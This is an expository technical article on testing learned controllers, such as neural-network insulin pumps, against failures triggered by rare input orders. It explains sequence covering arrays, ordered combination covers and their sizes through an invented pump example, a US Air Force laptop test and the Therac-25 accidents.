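# Coverage criteria for testing learned controllers against rare input sequences

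## How can the order of inputs make a learned controller fail?

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that repeatedly reads measurements from a physical system and chooses that system's next action. Before engineers let such a model dose a drug or brake a car, they test it in many situations, often in simulation. These tests can miss some failures that occur only when particular inputs arrive in an order nobody tried. One response is to use a coverage criterion, a rule that lists what a set of tests must exercise, such as every order of any three inputs, so that testers can measure how much of the list they have covered. The usefulness of that measurement depends on how input order causes failures, and understanding this requires studying the controller together with the system it controls.

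### The controller and its loop

A good medical example is automated insulin delivery, a treatment for type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose under the skin, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin, which changes the sensor's next reading. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, describe this as a continuous feedback loop. Engineers call it a closed loop, meaning that the controller and the system it controls each affect what the other does next.

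People designed the established dosing algorithms by hand, as formulas and models, but neural networks have now reached small trials. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a trial in which fifteen adults spent 20 hours in a hotel on each of two systems. The neural network kept their glucose in the target range 86% of the time, against 87% for the university's advanced conventional system, and used one-sixth of the computation. Another network, AIDANET, needs only 11 kilobytes of storage. Six adults used it for a week in a trial reviewed in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), who warn that such a small trial supports few conclusions.

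*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites work on an emergency-braking controller trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes over many trial runs. Each braking command changes the speed and distance on which the next command depends. In a power grid, a neural network might read line voltages and set how fast each battery charges. The charge in the batteries then limits what the network can do an hour later.

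### Why order matters even without memory

The simplest neural network has no memory. The same reading always produces the same action, and nothing carries over from one step to the next. It would be natural to think that the order of inputs cannot matter to such a network, and for the network alone this is right. For the loop it is wrong. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), the whole loop fits in one line:

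x⁺ = f(x, φ(x))

Here x is the current state of the physical system, φ(x) is the network's action in that state, and f is the physics that turns the two into the next state, x⁺. The network φ stores nothing between steps, but its input x still depends on earlier steps, because each state results from the previous state and action, back to the start.

An event is a discrete occurrence that affects the controller, such as a sensor dropout or an operator's command. If the system starts in state x, A(x) is its state after event A and the controller's response, and B(x) is the same for event B. Order matters whenever B(A(x)) differs from A(B(x)). They usually differ, because the controller has already acted on the system by the time the second event occurs.

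An example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Suppose a network receives only the current glucose reading and the current target, and gives one unit of insulin whenever the reading is more than 30 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) above the target. A user who plans to exercise raises the target from 120 to 150 and eats a snack that lifts her glucose from 120 to 165. If she raises the target first, the reading after the snack is 15 above target and the pump gives no insulin. If she eats first, the reading is 45 above target and the pump gives a unit of insulin before she changes the setting. After both steps, the network receives the same reading and target in either case, but if she ate first, she starts exercising with an extra unit of insulin in her body that no later command can remove.

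Doctors know this effect from real pumps. Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues (2024) warn in *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* that a snack before exercise can make the algorithm increase insulin delivery just when the user needs less. For exercise soon after a meal, they advise users to set the higher glucose target first and only then cut the meal dose, by about 25 to 33%. The German and Austrian diabetes societies recommend the same order in *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, although they grade this advice D, on a scale where A marks the best-supported. Both documents concern commercial systems, few if any of which run on a neural network, but a network would have the same problem because insulin can't be withdrawn once delivered. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues put its onset at 10 to 15 minutes after delivery and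 its peak at one to two hours, so each dose keeps acting well after the glucose reading that prompted it.

The loop also undermines the common practice of checking a network by comparing its outputs with good outputs on recorded data. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) introduces the term "Action Error" for the loss of performance when a network trained on recordings starts to act and so changes the states it meets. For example, AIDANET imitates an older dosing algorithm, and Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small automatic doses came within 0.0317 units of the original's, with no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. That is a close match for individual doses, but the remaining 1% could be scattered over the week or come one after another following some unusual run of events. In a closed loop, scattered errors would probably have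 little lasting effect, while clustered ones would add up.

### Memory inside the controller

Many controllers do have a memory. The easy way to provide one is to feed the network a history along with the present reading. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a learned insulin controller, G2P2C, that uses recent glucose and insulin data to infer that the user has eaten, so nobody has to announce the meal. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests simulated policies that receive glucose readings, the meal history and the "insulin on board", an estimate of how much of the earlier insulin has yet to act.

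A recurrent network stores its memory in a list of numbers, the hidden state h. At every step, it updates h using the old hidden state and the new reading y, so that h⁺ = g(h, y), and its action then depends on h. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the numbers in h represent. Two sequences that end in the same reading can produce different hidden states, so the network may act differently even if the body is in exactly the same condition.

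So the order of inputs can affect both the physical system and the controller's record of it, and the dangerous cases are often those in which the two disagree. For example, Tandem Diabetes Care's *Pump Reset Alarm* (2023) warns that when the t:slim X2 insulin pump resets, its figure for insulin on board goes to 0 units. Users should not rely on that figure straight after a reset, because it may leave out a recent dose that is still in the body.

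### An invented pump with six events

In this invented example, a neural network controls an insulin pump. No pump on the market works quite like this. In each test, the pump goes through six events, once each, in any order and half an hour apart.

| Event | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Meal | Glucose that keeps rising after the meal is over |
| Exercise | Lower glucose, and a body more sensitive to insulin |
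| Manual dose | Insulin that goes on acting for hours |
| Sensor recalibration | A shift in all later readings |
| Infusion-set change | A fresh tube and needle site, and a cleared record of insulin on board |
| Brief sensor dropout | A gap in the readings |

All of these events except the cleared record are ordinary. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* cites the standard advice to replace the infusion set every three days, and *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists wrong calibration values and lost sensor communication among the hazards. The cleared record is based on the Tandem reset but tied to a more frequent event.

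Six events have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders, and the pump fails in some of them. In one such order, the user gives herself a manual dose, and the pump adds it to its record of insulin on board. She later changes the infusion set, which resets the record to zero while the dose is still working. Then the sensor drops out. Without readings, the network has to estimate her glucose from the last values it received and its record of insulin. Because the record shows none, the estimate is too high, and the network orders a large correction. When the readings return, glucose is already falling and the network stops delivery at once, but the correction has yet to reach its peak. The two doses overlap, which clinicians call insulin stacking, and the user develops hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose).

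The failure occurs only when the manual dose comes first, then the set change, then the sensor dropout. If the set change comes before the dose, the record is correct when the dropout begins. If the dropout comes before the set change, the network is receiving live readings again by the time the record is wrong, and it holds back insulin because those readings show glucose falling. The other three events can occur at any point in the sequence, although in a real body a meal would soften the drop in glucose and exercise would deepen it. A trigger is the smallest ordered set of inputs that makes a given failure happen, and here it consists of the dose, the set change and the dropout, in that order.

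No step looks like a mistake on its own, and the network's correction would have been sensible if the record had been true. Zheng and colleagues argue that failures of whole systems often arise this way, through "sequences of individually plausible decisions" that together break a safety requirement. Their paper is a research agenda and does not count such cases. In ordinary software, an engineer might find the same flaw by inspecting the code that handles missing readings, but a network has no such code, and its response to a missing reading and an empty record is whatever training produced.

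### Deciding that a test has failed

Testers first try this sequence with the controller connected to a simulator, a program that imitates the physical system, rather than to a patient. Kwon and colleagues based their simulator on a long-established family of mathematical models of glucose and insulin. Its simulated patients differ in metabolism in ways that the controller cannot observe.

Each test run leaves a trace, which is the full record of its inputs, states and actions. Training already records much of this, and the testing method in *DreamTest* (2026) starts from that log, which contains each run's set-up, whether it passed or failed, and the observations and actions at every step. Because a controller keeps changing during training, a set-up that made an early version fail may not make the final one fail, so *DreamTest* reruns the set-ups with the finished controller before counting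 any failure.

The oracle is the rule that decides whether a trace counts as a failure. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a set of unsafe states for every time step in its formal definition of a neural feedback system, and a simple oracle can count a trace as a failure if the state is ever in the unsafe set. That set has to be chosen carefully. Kwon and colleagues put the clinical limits for glucose at 70 and 180 mg/dL, but an oracle that failed every trace with a single reading outside those limits would fail nearly everyone. AIDANET users spent only about 68% of their time within them when the pump ran without meal announcements. For the invented pump, the oracle therefore counts a trace as a failure only if glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, the threshold that Kwon and colleagues give for severe hypoglycaemia.

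### Three senses of "rare"

People call a failure like this one rare, and they may mean any of three things.

A failure can be rare in use. The failure rate, which is the probability that one test or one hour of use ends in failure, depends on the inputs the controller receives. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the user changes her infusion set every three days, that one change in ten comes soon after a manual dose, and that a sensor dropout follows one in fifty of those changes. The trigger then occurs about once every 1,500 days, or about four years. Moser and colleagues cite an estimate of 800,000 people on automated insulin delivery. If all of them wore this pump, the trigger would occur more than 500 times a day.

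A failure can also be rare by order, meaning that few of the possible orders contain its trigger. The pump's failure is not rare in this sense. Dose, set change and dropout can occur in six relative orders, each equally common among the 720 orders of all six events, so 120 of the 720 have them in the fatal order. A tester who shuffled the six events at random would trigger the failure about once in six tries. A trigger that needed all six events in one exact order would turn up about once in 720 tries.

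An input sequence can also be rare because of its timing, when a failure requires particular gaps between events as well as a particular order. If the user's dropout came a day after her manual dose, the insulin would be gone and the order would do no harm. Timing matters in real pumps too. Moser and colleagues recommend raising the glucose target one to two hours before exercise, and give that advice their top grade for evidence. Raising it at the start of exercise is less likely to prevent low glucose, even though the order of events is the same. Timing faults also killed people in the Therac-25 radiation-therapy accidents of the 1980s.

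How well random testing works depends heavily on which kind of rarity the tester faces. Random testing draws each test from a stated distribution, and the natural choice is the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the controller will receive in use. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026) contains a typical attempt at such a profile for meals. Each simulated day includes breakfast with probability 0.95, at a time drawn from a bell curve centred on 7:00 and cut off at 5:00 and 9:00. Tests drawn this way give a fair estimate of the failure rate if people do eat like that, but they will never include a breakfast at 11:00. For the invented pump, a tester who drew days from the operational profile would need about 1,500 of them to expect one failure, whereas the tester who shuffled the events needed six tests.

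The profile may also be wrong. Kwon and colleagues tested learned insulin policies on simulated patients that were not used in training. For all eight training methods, policies that had stayed within their safety limits on the training patients frequently broke them on the new ones. A failure rate measured on one population may therefore not hold for another.

A coverage criterion for order requires each order on its list to be tested at least once, so testers don't have to guess how often each one occurs. *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supports listing short orders. In the failure reports that NIST researchers reviewed, failures involving a sequence generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not necessarily immediately before it. The invented failure has this form, and ten tests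 are enough to run any three of six events in every order. However, NIST doesn't say how many reports were reviewed, and its worked example is a factory control program. The value of a short list for testing neural networks depends on whether their failures also involve the order of two or three events, which is a separate question.

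## How can a few tests cover every order of a few events?

Ten tests can cover every order of any three of the pump's six events because each test covers many of these orders. There are 120 three-event orders (6 × 5 × 4), and one run through all six events covers 20 of them, one for each group of three events. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues turned this observation into a general method in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (2012).

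### What the array guarantees

A sequence covering array is a table in which each row is a test that contains all n events once each, in some order. The array has strength t if, for every choice of t events and every order of them, at least one row contains those events in that order. Other events may come in between, so the row a, d, c, f, b, e covers the order d, b, e.

Their smallest example has four events and strength three:

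| Test | Three-event orders it contains |
|---|---|
| a d b c | adb, adc, abc, dbc |
| b a c d | bac, bad, bcd, acd |
| b d c a | bdc, bda, bca, dca |
| c a b d | cab, cad, cbd, abd |
| c d b a | cdb, cda, cba, dba |
| d a c b | dac, dab, dcb, acb |

Four events have 24 three-event orders (4 × 3 × 2), and each test contains four of them. Six tests contain 24 in total, so this array repeats none, and no smaller array could cover them all. In general, a suite of strength t needs at least t! tests (t! is t × (t − 1) × … × 1), because any t events have t! orders and each test can contain only one of them.

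Two tests can cover both orders of every pair of events, however long the list is. The tester runs all the events in any order, then in reverse, which switches the order of every pair. This is a weak check for the pump, though, because the two tests cover only two of the six possible orders of any three events. If the tester picks the first order at random, there is a one in three chance that either test runs the dose, the set change and the dropout in the fatal order.

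### Building a suite one test at a time

For strength three and above, Kuhn and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, one that takes the best available next step and never revisits it:

1. List every t-event order and mark them all as uncovered.
2. Draw a fixed number of random orderings of the whole event list, as candidate tests.
3. Count the uncovered orders in each candidate, and add the candidate with the most to the suite.
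4. Cross those orders off the list.
5. If any orders remain, add the same test in reverse and cross off the orders in it.
6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Step 5 gives the algorithm a good test without a search, because the reversed test always covers exactly as many new orders as the test before it. Suppose the chosen test is the first to cover a–b–c. The algorithm adds each test together with its reversal, so any earlier round that covered c–b–a would also have covered a–b–c. No earlier round covered a–b–c, so c–b–a must be uncovered too. The chosen test cannot contain both orders, so its reversal is the first to cover c–b–a. The same argument applies to every other new order in the chosen test.

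An averaging argument limits how long the process can take. Any t events appear equally often in each of their t! relative orders across all possible tests, so each t-event order occurs in exactly 1/t! of those tests. If U orders are still uncovered, the average test therefore contains U/t! of them, and the best test contains at least that many. Each well-chosen test removes at least 1/t! of what is left, so after k tests the number remaining is at most

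U₀ × (1 − 1/t!)ᵏ, where U₀ = n × (n − 1) × … × (n − t + 1).

The suite is complete once the number of uncovered orders falls below one. For three-event orders of the pump's six events, the initial number, U₀, is 120, and each test covers at least a sixth of those remaining. Rounding down to whole orders, the count falls from 120 to at most 100, then 83, then 69, and reaches zero after at most 20 tests.

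The same formula shows why the suite grows with the logarithm of the number of events. Doubling a long list multiplies the number of three-event orders by about eight. Each test removes a sixth of the orders still uncovered, so eleven or twelve more tests are enough to offset the increase, whether the list grows from 50 events to 100 or from 500 to 1,000.

The algorithm might not meet this guarantee, because step 2 samples tests at random and could draw only below-average ones. Chee, Colbourn and colleagues (2013), in *Sequence Covering Arrays*, solve this by building each test one event at a time. For each position where the next event could go, their program calculates how many uncovered orders a random completion of the test would contain on average. The mean of these averages across all positions equals the average before the event was placed, so at least one position does not lower it.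 The program always chooses the position with the highest average, so the finished test covers at least U/t! new orders. For a fixed strength, the running time grows polynomially with the number of events.

### How large the suites are

In practice, the suites are much smaller than the guaranteed limit. The table lists the sizes of suites from Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm alongside those of smaller suites from later work.

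| Events | All possible orders | Three-way tests, Kuhn and colleagues | Three-way tests, later | Four-way tests, Kuhn and colleagues | Four-way tests, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 8 | 38 | 24 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 9 | 72 | 51 |
| 80 | about 7 × 10¹¹⁸ | 42 | 17 | 264 | 168 |

Adding events requires few extra tests, but raising the strength requires many more, because each test is guaranteed to cover only 1/24 of the remaining orders at strength four and 1/120 at strength five. Chee and colleagues used 318 tests for five-way coverage of ten events.

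The first row applies to the insulin pump. At half an hour per event, a test takes about three hours, so ten tests take 30 hours and all 720 orders take 90 days. On a real pump running in real time, that difference determines whether the testing gets done. In a fast simulator it hardly matters, so a tester with only six events should probably run all 720 orders. With ten events, running every order would take more than three million runs, even in a simulator.

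At least one of the ten tests is certain to contain the dose, the set change and the dropout in the fatal order. But the guarantee covers only three events. If the pump failed only when a meal came before those three, the ten tests could easily miss the failure, because each test contains 15 of the 360 four-event orders, so ten contain at most 150. The suite in the table needs 38 tests to cover all 360, and the best suite needs 24.

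### An eight-test suite for the pump

Colbourn's *Linear Extensions and Sequence Covering Arrays* describes a construction by the mathematician Tarui that suits six events. Each event gets a four-digit label with two 1s and two 0s, and there are exactly six such labels: meal 1100, exercise 1010, manual dose 1001, recalibration 0110, set change 0101 and dropout 0011. Each digit position gives two tests. Both run the events with a 1 in that position before the events with a 0, but the second test reverses the order within each group.

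| Test | Digit | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | meal, exercise, dose, recalibration, set change, dropout |
| 2 | First | dose, exercise, meal, dropout, set change, recalibration |
| 3 | Second | meal, recalibration, set change, exercise, dose, dropout |
| 4 | Second | set change, recalibration, meal, dropout, dose, exercise |
| 5 | Third | exercise, recalibration, dropout, meal, dose, set change |
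| 6 | Third | dropout, recalibration, exercise, set change, dose, meal |
| 7 | Fourth | dose, set change, dropout, meal, exercise, recalibration |
| 8 | Fourth | dropout, set change, dose, recalibration, exercise, meal |

The fatal order shows why this works. The dose has a 1 in the first digit and the dropout has a 0, so tests 1 and 2 both run the dose before the dropout. The set change also has a 0 there, so it is in the dropout's group, and one of the two tests, test 1, must run it before the dropout. Test 7 also contains the fatal order. The argument holds for any three events, because for any two different labels with the same number of 1s, there is always a digit where the first has a 1 and the second has a 0.

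Eight is also the minimum for six events. In *Event-Sequence Testing using Answer-Set Programming*, Brain, Erdem and colleagues (2012) gave a solver the rules that a suite must satisfy. A solver is a program that either finds a solution or establishes that none exists, and it established that no seven-test suite exists for six events. It also ruled out any eight-test suite in which every second test reverses the one before. Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm always adds the reversal, so it can never find the smallest suite for six events. With longer lists, Chee and colleagues' program also usually found smaller three-way suites without reversals, even though adding reversals improves the guaranteed limit, and they could not explain why.

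### How small a suite can be

*A polynomial construction of perfect sequence covering arrays* (2022) recounts that the mathematician Spencer studied these arrays in the early 1970s while extending a problem about partially ordered sets. Kuhn and colleagues believed that nobody had described the arrays before they did, but testers could already draw on decades of results about minimum sizes.

Ordinary covering arrays, which ignore order, give a lower limit on the number of tests. A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. A three-way sequence suite can be turned into one by picking an event, say d, and replacing each test with a row of digits, with 1 for each event that comes before d and 0 for each event that comes after it. The four-event suite above becomes 100, 111, 010, 111, 001 and 000, where the digits stand for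 a, b and c. Any two of those events appear with d in all six orders, so their two columns contain 11, 10, 01 and 00. The rows therefore form a covering array for pairs of on–off parameters, and the sequence suite needs at least as many tests as the smallest such array.

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for that smallest size. N tests can cover all pairs of at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) on–off parameters, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Using one of eighty events as the reference leaves 79 parameters. Nine tests can handle 56 parameters and ten can handle 126, so a three-way suite for eighty events needs at least ten tests.

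Chee and colleagues' best suite for eighty events has 17 tests. They combined an eight-test suite for eight events with a nine-test suite for ten, using a construction that multiplies the numbers of events but only adds the numbers of tests. The minimum is therefore between 10 and 17, far below the 42 tests that the original algorithm produced. For very long lists, Yuster gives the minimum three-way size as between about 1.39 and 2 times the base-2 logarithm of the number of events (*Perfect sequence covering arrays*, 2020). Doubling such a list therefore needs to add at most about two tests on average, compared with the eight to ten it adds in Kuhn and colleagues' table.

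t! tests are rarely enough, although six were enough for four events at strength three. Chee and colleagues prove that t! tests can be enough only if there are fewer than 2t events. At strength three, they are not enough for five or more events. Yuster also studied "perfect" arrays, which contain every t-event order equally often. A perfect array gives each order the same number of chances to cause a failure, which would help if the system does not always respond the same way. The size of a perfect three-way array must grow at least in proportion to the number of events, so eighty events need at least eighty tests. Six events need only twelve, according to *A group-based structure for perfect sequence covering arrays* (2022).

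### The Air Force laptop

The method grew out of a US Air Force problem. Higdon worked with a test squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The system under test was a laptop that exchanged data with several devices, but confidentiality rules prevented a full description of it. The test procedure had eight steps: boot the laptop, open an application, run a scan, and connect five peripherals, P-1 to P-5. The testers knew from experience that some peripherals failed if a partner device was missing at start-up.

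Eight steps have 40,320 orders. Many are impossible, because the scan requires the application, which requires a booted laptop, and others are redundant. Removing these left about 7,000 orders, far too many for people plugging in cables by hand. The testers had previously used Latin squares, tables in which every event takes every position once. For four events, a Latin square covers all two-event orders but only half of the three-event orders.

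Kuhn and colleagues left out the boot step and generated a three-way suite of twelve tests for the other seven steps. Six of the twelve tests ran the scan before opening the application. In two of those six, the two steps were adjacent, so the team swapped them. They replaced each of the other four with several valid variants, because a single repaired test would have lost some of the orders the original covered. They also varied which USB port each of three peripherals used. In one of the final tests, the operator booted the laptop, connected P-5 and P-2, opened the application, connected P-1, P-4 and P-3, and ran the scan. A last test connected all the peripherals before booting, which brought the total to 19 by Brain and colleagues' count.

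The tests exposed several errors that no pair of events could explain. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that a two-test suite for pairs would have missed them. That is a little too strong, because two tests also contain some three-event orders and might have triggered one of these errors by chance. The paper doesn't give the number of errors or the orders behind them, and the team did not run another suite of the same size for comparison. The result is good evidence that three-event triggers occur in real equipment, but weak evidence of how often.

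### When some orders are forbidden

Running any order and its reverse doesn't work for the laptop, even for pairs, because reversing a valid test puts the scan before the application is opened. Two tests can still cover the pairs, but the tester has to design them. The first test connects P-1 through P-5 and then boots, opens and scans. The second boots, opens and scans, and then connects P-5 through P-1.

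The averaging argument also fails. The boot, the application, the scan and just two peripherals have 20 valid orders, and only one has the scan followed by the two peripherals in a given order. If every order were valid, a sixth of them would contain that three-event order.

No known method is fast in every case for longer lists with many restrictions. Chee and colleagues show that when some events must precede others, finding the smallest suite is NP-complete, even for pairs. If the rules involve three events, such as "b must come between a and c", finding even one valid test can be just as hard. Restrictions cause the same jump in difficulty for ordinary covering arrays, and Serra and colleagues note that testers often handle forbidden combinations ad hoc, by altering a suite built without accounting for them.

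There are two main ways to do better. The later version of Kuhn and colleagues' program accepts a list of forbidden pairs, adds only tests that respect it, and turns off the reversal step. Brain and colleagues put the restrictions into their solver's rules and applied this to the laptop. When excluding the forbidden orders was the only change, the smallest suite grew from eight tests to nine, because each valid test covered fewer of the orders that mattered. The order of peripherals connected before the boot made no difference to the laptop, so they stopped requiring every such order, and the minimum fell back to eight. Those eight tests also ran each USB peripheral in each port and included as many four-event orders as the solver could find in the time allowed. The original plan had 19 tests, but only the sizes can be compared, since Brain and colleagues report no errors found with the smaller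 plan.

A tester should exclude orders that cannot happen, but keep orders that users are only told to avoid. The laptop cannot run a scan in an application that is not open. A pump's manual might tell users not to change the infusion set soon after a manual dose, but some users would do it anyway. If the tester treated that instruction as a constraint, the suite would leave out the order that makes the invented pump fail. Kuhn and colleagues similarly note that operators may be told to follow one order but will sometimes get it wrong.

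### When events repeat

Each test in a sequence covering array uses every event exactly once, but a person eats several times a day and a sensor can drop out twice in an evening. If the pump failed only after a dropout, a set change and a second dropout, no test in the array would contain that sequence, yet the suite would still have complete three-way coverage.

Kuhn and colleagues describe an alternative that Yuan, Cohen and Memon used for graphical user interfaces. It treats each position in the test as a parameter and the event in that position as its value, so an ordinary covering array can fill the positions and events can repeat. This method needs many more tests. With six possible events per position, any three positions have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and each test covers only one of them, so three-way coverage takes at least 216 tests.

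If the tester expects only one or two events to repeat, it takes less work to list each occurrence as a separate event, such as "first dropout" and "second dropout", and to forbid the second from coming before the first. The pump then has seven events and one forbidden pair, which the later programs can handle. But the tester has to decide in advance how many times each event may occur, and the tests would again miss a failure that needs a third dropout.

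## What if the trigger is a series of readings, or depends on timing?

Each test in a sequence covering array runs every event once, and the array covers only the order of events. A learned controller usually reads several values at each step, and the same values can recur. Suppose the invented pump now works in half-hour steps, and the tester sets four on–off inputs at each step: whether the user eats, whether exercise mode is on, whether she gives herself a manual dose, and whether the sensor signal drops out. A failure might occur only when one combination of these values is followed some steps later by a different combination.

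### Covering the values at one step

An ordinary covering array, which contains every combination of values of any t parameters, deals with a single step. For the pump's four inputs and t = 2, five rows are enough:

| Row | Meal | Exercise mode | Manual dose | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

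Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. The six pairs of inputs have four settings each, so the table covers 24 two-way combinations in five rows, compared with 16 rows for testing every possibility. The difference grows with the number of inputs. Six rows can cover all pairs of ten on–off inputs, which have 1,024 possible rows.

Testers have to divide a numerical reading such as glucose into a few bands for the table, perhaps low, in range and high. The guarantee then covers each band but not every value inside it.

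Finding the smallest table is NP-hard for large sets of inputs, so testers normally use greedy tools, which produce more rows than necessary. In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two such tools on 100 random set-ups and found that covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. Extra rows add even more work when order matters, because the methods below use each row many times.

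### Covering combinations in order

*Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) points out that ordinary covering arrays are based on the assumption that order has no effect on whether a test reveals a fault. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker drop this assumption in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (2023). They define an ordered combination cover, a series of rows in which every t-way combination is followed, at some later row, by every t-way combination, including itself. This covers orders of length two, and a longer cover includes every order of s combinations. Other rows may come in between. The tester has to run the rows as one continuous series, because resetting the system between rows would erase the effects of the earlier ones.

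With p parameters of v values each, the number of orders to cover is

(vᵗ × C(p, t))ˢ

For the pump's four inputs and pairs of values, this gives 24 × 24 = 576 orders of length two and 13,824 of length three. Checking each one soon becomes impractical, but it is also unnecessary, because Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker prove that a series covers all s-long orders of t-way combinations exactly when it contains s covering arrays of strength t, one after another.

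An example shows why s arrays are enough. Suppose the pump fails if the user takes a manual dose in exercise mode and, at some later step, the signal drops out when she isn't eating. In the table above, a dose in exercise mode appears in rows 2 and 5, but a lost signal without a meal appears only in row 2, so one pass through the table never has them in the right order. On a second pass, row 2 comes after rows 2 and 5 of the first pass, so the trigger occurs. This works for any two combinations because the first array must contain the earlier one and the second array must contain the later one.

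Any series that covers every ordered pair of combinations must contain two covering arrays, one after the other. The rows from the top down to the point where every combination has appeared form the first array. At least one combination, L, appears for the first time in the last of these rows, so anything that follows L must come in a later row. A complete cover needs every combination to follow L, so the later rows must also form a covering array. For longer orders, the same argument applies again to the rows that remain.

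Kuhn and colleagues' example covers the 576 orders with two six-row arrays, or 12 rows. Using the five-row table twice takes ten, and the theorem implies that no series can use fewer, because four on–off inputs need at least five rows per array. Five more rows cover all 13,824 orders of length three. The number of rows therefore grows in proportion to s, while the number of orders is multiplied by 24 each time s increases by one.

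The proof also gives testers a quick way to measure the coverage of a log of inputs from earlier runs. They tick off each combination as it appears in the log, and when the list is complete, they start a new one at the next row. The number of completed lists is the length of the longest orderings that the log fully covers. For a learned controller, only logs from the finished version should count toward coverage.

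The theorem has an important limit in a closed loop, because Kuhn and colleagues allow for forbidden combinations within a row but not for restrictions between rows. A glucose reading can't jump from low to high in one step, and the tester can't set it freely because it depends on the doses the controller has already given. The method therefore suits inputs that the tester controls directly, such as meals, settings and sensor faults. Feeding the network invented glucose readings would make every order possible, but it would also remove the feedback through which the order of inputs causes harm.

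### When the parts must be back to back

Some failures occur only when one combination of parameter values immediately follows another. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a file system in which one parameter sets whether a test reads or writes, and another sets whether it begins at the start of the file. Writing from the start fills the file, and the fault appears if the next test tries to write from where the last one stopped. In their six-row array, test 3 writes from the last position, test 4 writes from the start, and test 5 reads. Running the six tests twice covers all 576 orders, but the fault stays hidden because a read follows the write that fills the file each time. Swapping tests 3 and 4 exposes the fault.

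An adjacent ordered combination cover contains every s-long order of combinations in consecutive rows. Kuhn and colleagues build one from a de Bruijn sequence, which is a cyclic string that contains every possible run of s symbols exactly once. With two symbols and s = 2, the string 1122 contains 11, 12 and 22, and going round from the end to the start gives 21. The construction has four steps:

1. Make a covering array and number its rows from 1 to k.
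2. Write a de Bruijn sequence of the row numbers for runs of length s. It has kˢ numbers.
3. Replace each number with the row it stands for.
4. Repeat the first s − 1 rows of this series at the end, because a series of tests doesn't join up in a circle.

Every combination appears in some row of the array, and every run of s rows appears in the series, so every run of s combinations appears in the series too. The series is kˢ + s − 1 rows long.

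The last step is easy to get wrong. The paper's worked example has nine on–off inputs, a six-row array and s = 2, which should give 37 rows, but the printed series has 36. It begins with row 1 and ends with row 6, so row 6 is never followed by row 1. The series would therefore miss a failure that needed a combination found only in row 6 and then one found only in row 1. The written instructions are also slightly wrong, since they repeat the first rows of the covering array instead of the first rows of the series, which leaves gaps when s is three or more.

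The requirement that rows be consecutive makes long orders extremely expensive. With a six-row array, the two kinds of cover compare as follows:

| Length of order (s) | Rows needed if others may come between | Rows in the back-to-back series |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 37 |
| 3 | 18 | 218 |
| 5 | 30 | 7,780 |
| 10 | 60 | 60,466,185 |

At half an hour per row, the last series represents more than 3,400 years of pump use. A better construction could shorten it, but any complete series would still need more than a million rows. Any two on–off inputs have four joint settings, so they have 4¹⁰ possible histories over ten consecutive steps, and each starting row can show only one. That length is a problem for testers looking for long triggers that someone has planted on purpose.

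The choice between the two covers depends on the kind of failure the tester expects. The failure reports that NIST reviewed support the cover that requires less testing, because one event generally only had to come before another at some point to cause the failure. A controller with a short memory might behave differently, since the effect of one combination could fade before the next arrives.

### The Therac-25

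The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation-therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs two that happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where an ordinary correction made quickly triggered the overdoses.

In March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return several times to keep the other values, and turned the beam on. *The Operator Interface* explains that the maker had added the return-key shortcut because operators complained that entering a treatment took too long. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed an underdose. Such pauses were common and had been harmless, so she pressed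 the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, and he died five months later. In April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the March accident without reproducing the malfunction. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce it. The malfunction depended on how fast she edited the prescription, and Hager needed practice before he could type quickly enough. An AECL engineer then tried and couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to go faster.

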